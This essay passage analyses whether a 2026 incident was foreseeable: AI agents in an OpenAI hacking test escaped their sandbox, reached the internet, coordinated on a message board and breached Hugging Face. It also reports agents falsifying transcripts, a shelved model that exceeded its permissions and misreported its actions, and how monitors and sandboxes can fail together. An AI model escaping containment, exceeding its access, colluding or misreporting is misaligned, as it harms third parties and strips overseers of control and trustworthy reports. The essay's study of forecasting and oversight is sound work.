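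Hardly anyone could have forecast these details. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, already knew the attack had happened when she started work, but in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she lists five things she still got wrong, including the number of agents, their goal, and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

A much coarser forecast might have been enough: agents that cannot complete a task will look for ways around their restrictions, and some will succeed. OpenAI's technical report gives the evidence that existed by early July:

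| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed |
| 26 May | Other agents succeeded by this date, and an internal team noticed at around the same time |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
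| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after blocking the routes it had found |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |

On 7 July, a forecaster could have counted two successful escapes from the intended limits in six weeks. At that rate, the chance of another in the next week was about 28%. Suppose, using invented figures, that one escape in ten leads to a break-in at another company, a break-in costs $50 million, and delaying the tests for a week costs $1 million. The risk of a break-in that week is then about 3%, and delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. OpenAI could reasonably have expected its repairs to lower the risk. But the forecaster could have made this calculation without knowing what the next software flaw would be or what the agents wanted.

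OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The exact sequence may have been rare, but agents had been getting around the same service since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This was partly because none of the decision-makers had the whole record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded on 5 July did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

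A forecaster could also have looked at which tasks the agents were given. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Nobody had measured this link beforehand, but OpenAI could have chosen to watch the agents with unsolved tasks more closely.

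OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Under the company's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This follows the same logic as reviewing more when unsure.

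METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents make it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable, but working out how often it happens also requires knowing how many times agents ran.

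### A forecast that stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks. But it also exceeded its permissions and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI shelved the release, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

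OpenAI needed only to expect that a model that exceeded its permissions in tests would also do so in use, and to have a standard that could stop the release. It could act without predicting which user's files the model would wrongly change.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the decision was right. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. A forecast that stops a release is also hard to score, because nobody sees how the model would have behaved with the public. OpenAI could still score part of the forecast by predicting the results of a small, closely monitored trial.

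### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

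On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards successful results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documents should ideally be full safety cases, but that this is a long-term aim. It says making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of AI capability adds complexity.

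Such a document has to forecast the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests of the current weights help, but forecasts based on them become less reliable as soon as training resumes, so the argument has to rely largely on limits that should hold however the model turns out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes this approach. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Evidence about the model's own behaviour becomes more important as the model gains wider access.

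When a system has several safeguards, the forecast depends heavily on whether they fail together. Suppose a sandbox fails to contain a model in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, 0.05% of runs end in an unnoticed escape. If every model that can escape can also deceive the monitor, the figure is 1%, 20 times as high. The July incident gives some reason to worry that safeguards will fail together. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

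Under the proposal, several senior managers would also review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026). Giving each manager a veto is like acting on the highest of several risk estimates, which gives some protection if most reviewers understate the risk. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

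### Foreseeable in kind but not in detail

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether someone should have foreseen the harm. British negligence law does not usually require them to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In Hughes v Lord Advocate, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The Post Office was liable because a lamp could obviously burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

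Soon afterwards, the English Court of Appeal decided a similar case, Doughty v Turner Manufacturing, the other way. A cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. The result can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. A court would probably find that OpenAI could not have foreseen agents using particular unknown software flaws. But if it asked more broadly whether agents taking a hacking test might get out and attack another company, it would have to consider the events of May and June.

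A developer shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by choosing not to test. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, while the developers who could foresee it with enough work have the least incentive to try. Rane would base responsibility on how each party acted on what it knew about the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and considers whether any available method, applied diligently, could have predicted the harm. Under that standard, a developer gains nothing by avoiding written forecasts that a court might later read.

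### Whether to restrict or to rely on tested forecasts

Some people think being unable to predict an AI system's behavior in detail is itself a reason to restrict its deployment. Rane proposes a legal presumption against using AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could overcome the presumption with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses.

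OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate at each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

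The proposed thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is calculated directly from the model's loss, so it is as imperfect a guide to what the model can do as the loss is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

The opposing view is that tested forecasts within known limits are enough, as they are in other fields of engineering. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that checking a general-purpose system in every possible situation is no longer feasible, and that predicting where it will work is more practical. Bridge engineers test materials, set a maximum load well below the point of failure, and inspect the bridge regularly, without predicting how every crack will grow. A rule against using any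 system whose behaviour can't be predicted in detail would also prevent employers from hiring people.

The comparison with bridges is weaker for capable agents because they may look for weak points, which the lorries crossing a bridge do not do. OpenAI warns in its technical report that groups of agents may find a single configuration error in an otherwise perfect environment. Engineers can also learn from many similar bridges over decades, while a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody has measured.

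A tested forecast is probably enough for the agent that pays invoices if the payment software enforces a $1,000 limit and the company can afford the remaining losses. A low failure rate in testing is much less reassuring for an agent that can find unknown software flaws, because one failure can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Its developer should limit its access until the limits have withstood serious attempts to break them, and retest them whenever the model or its surroundings change.
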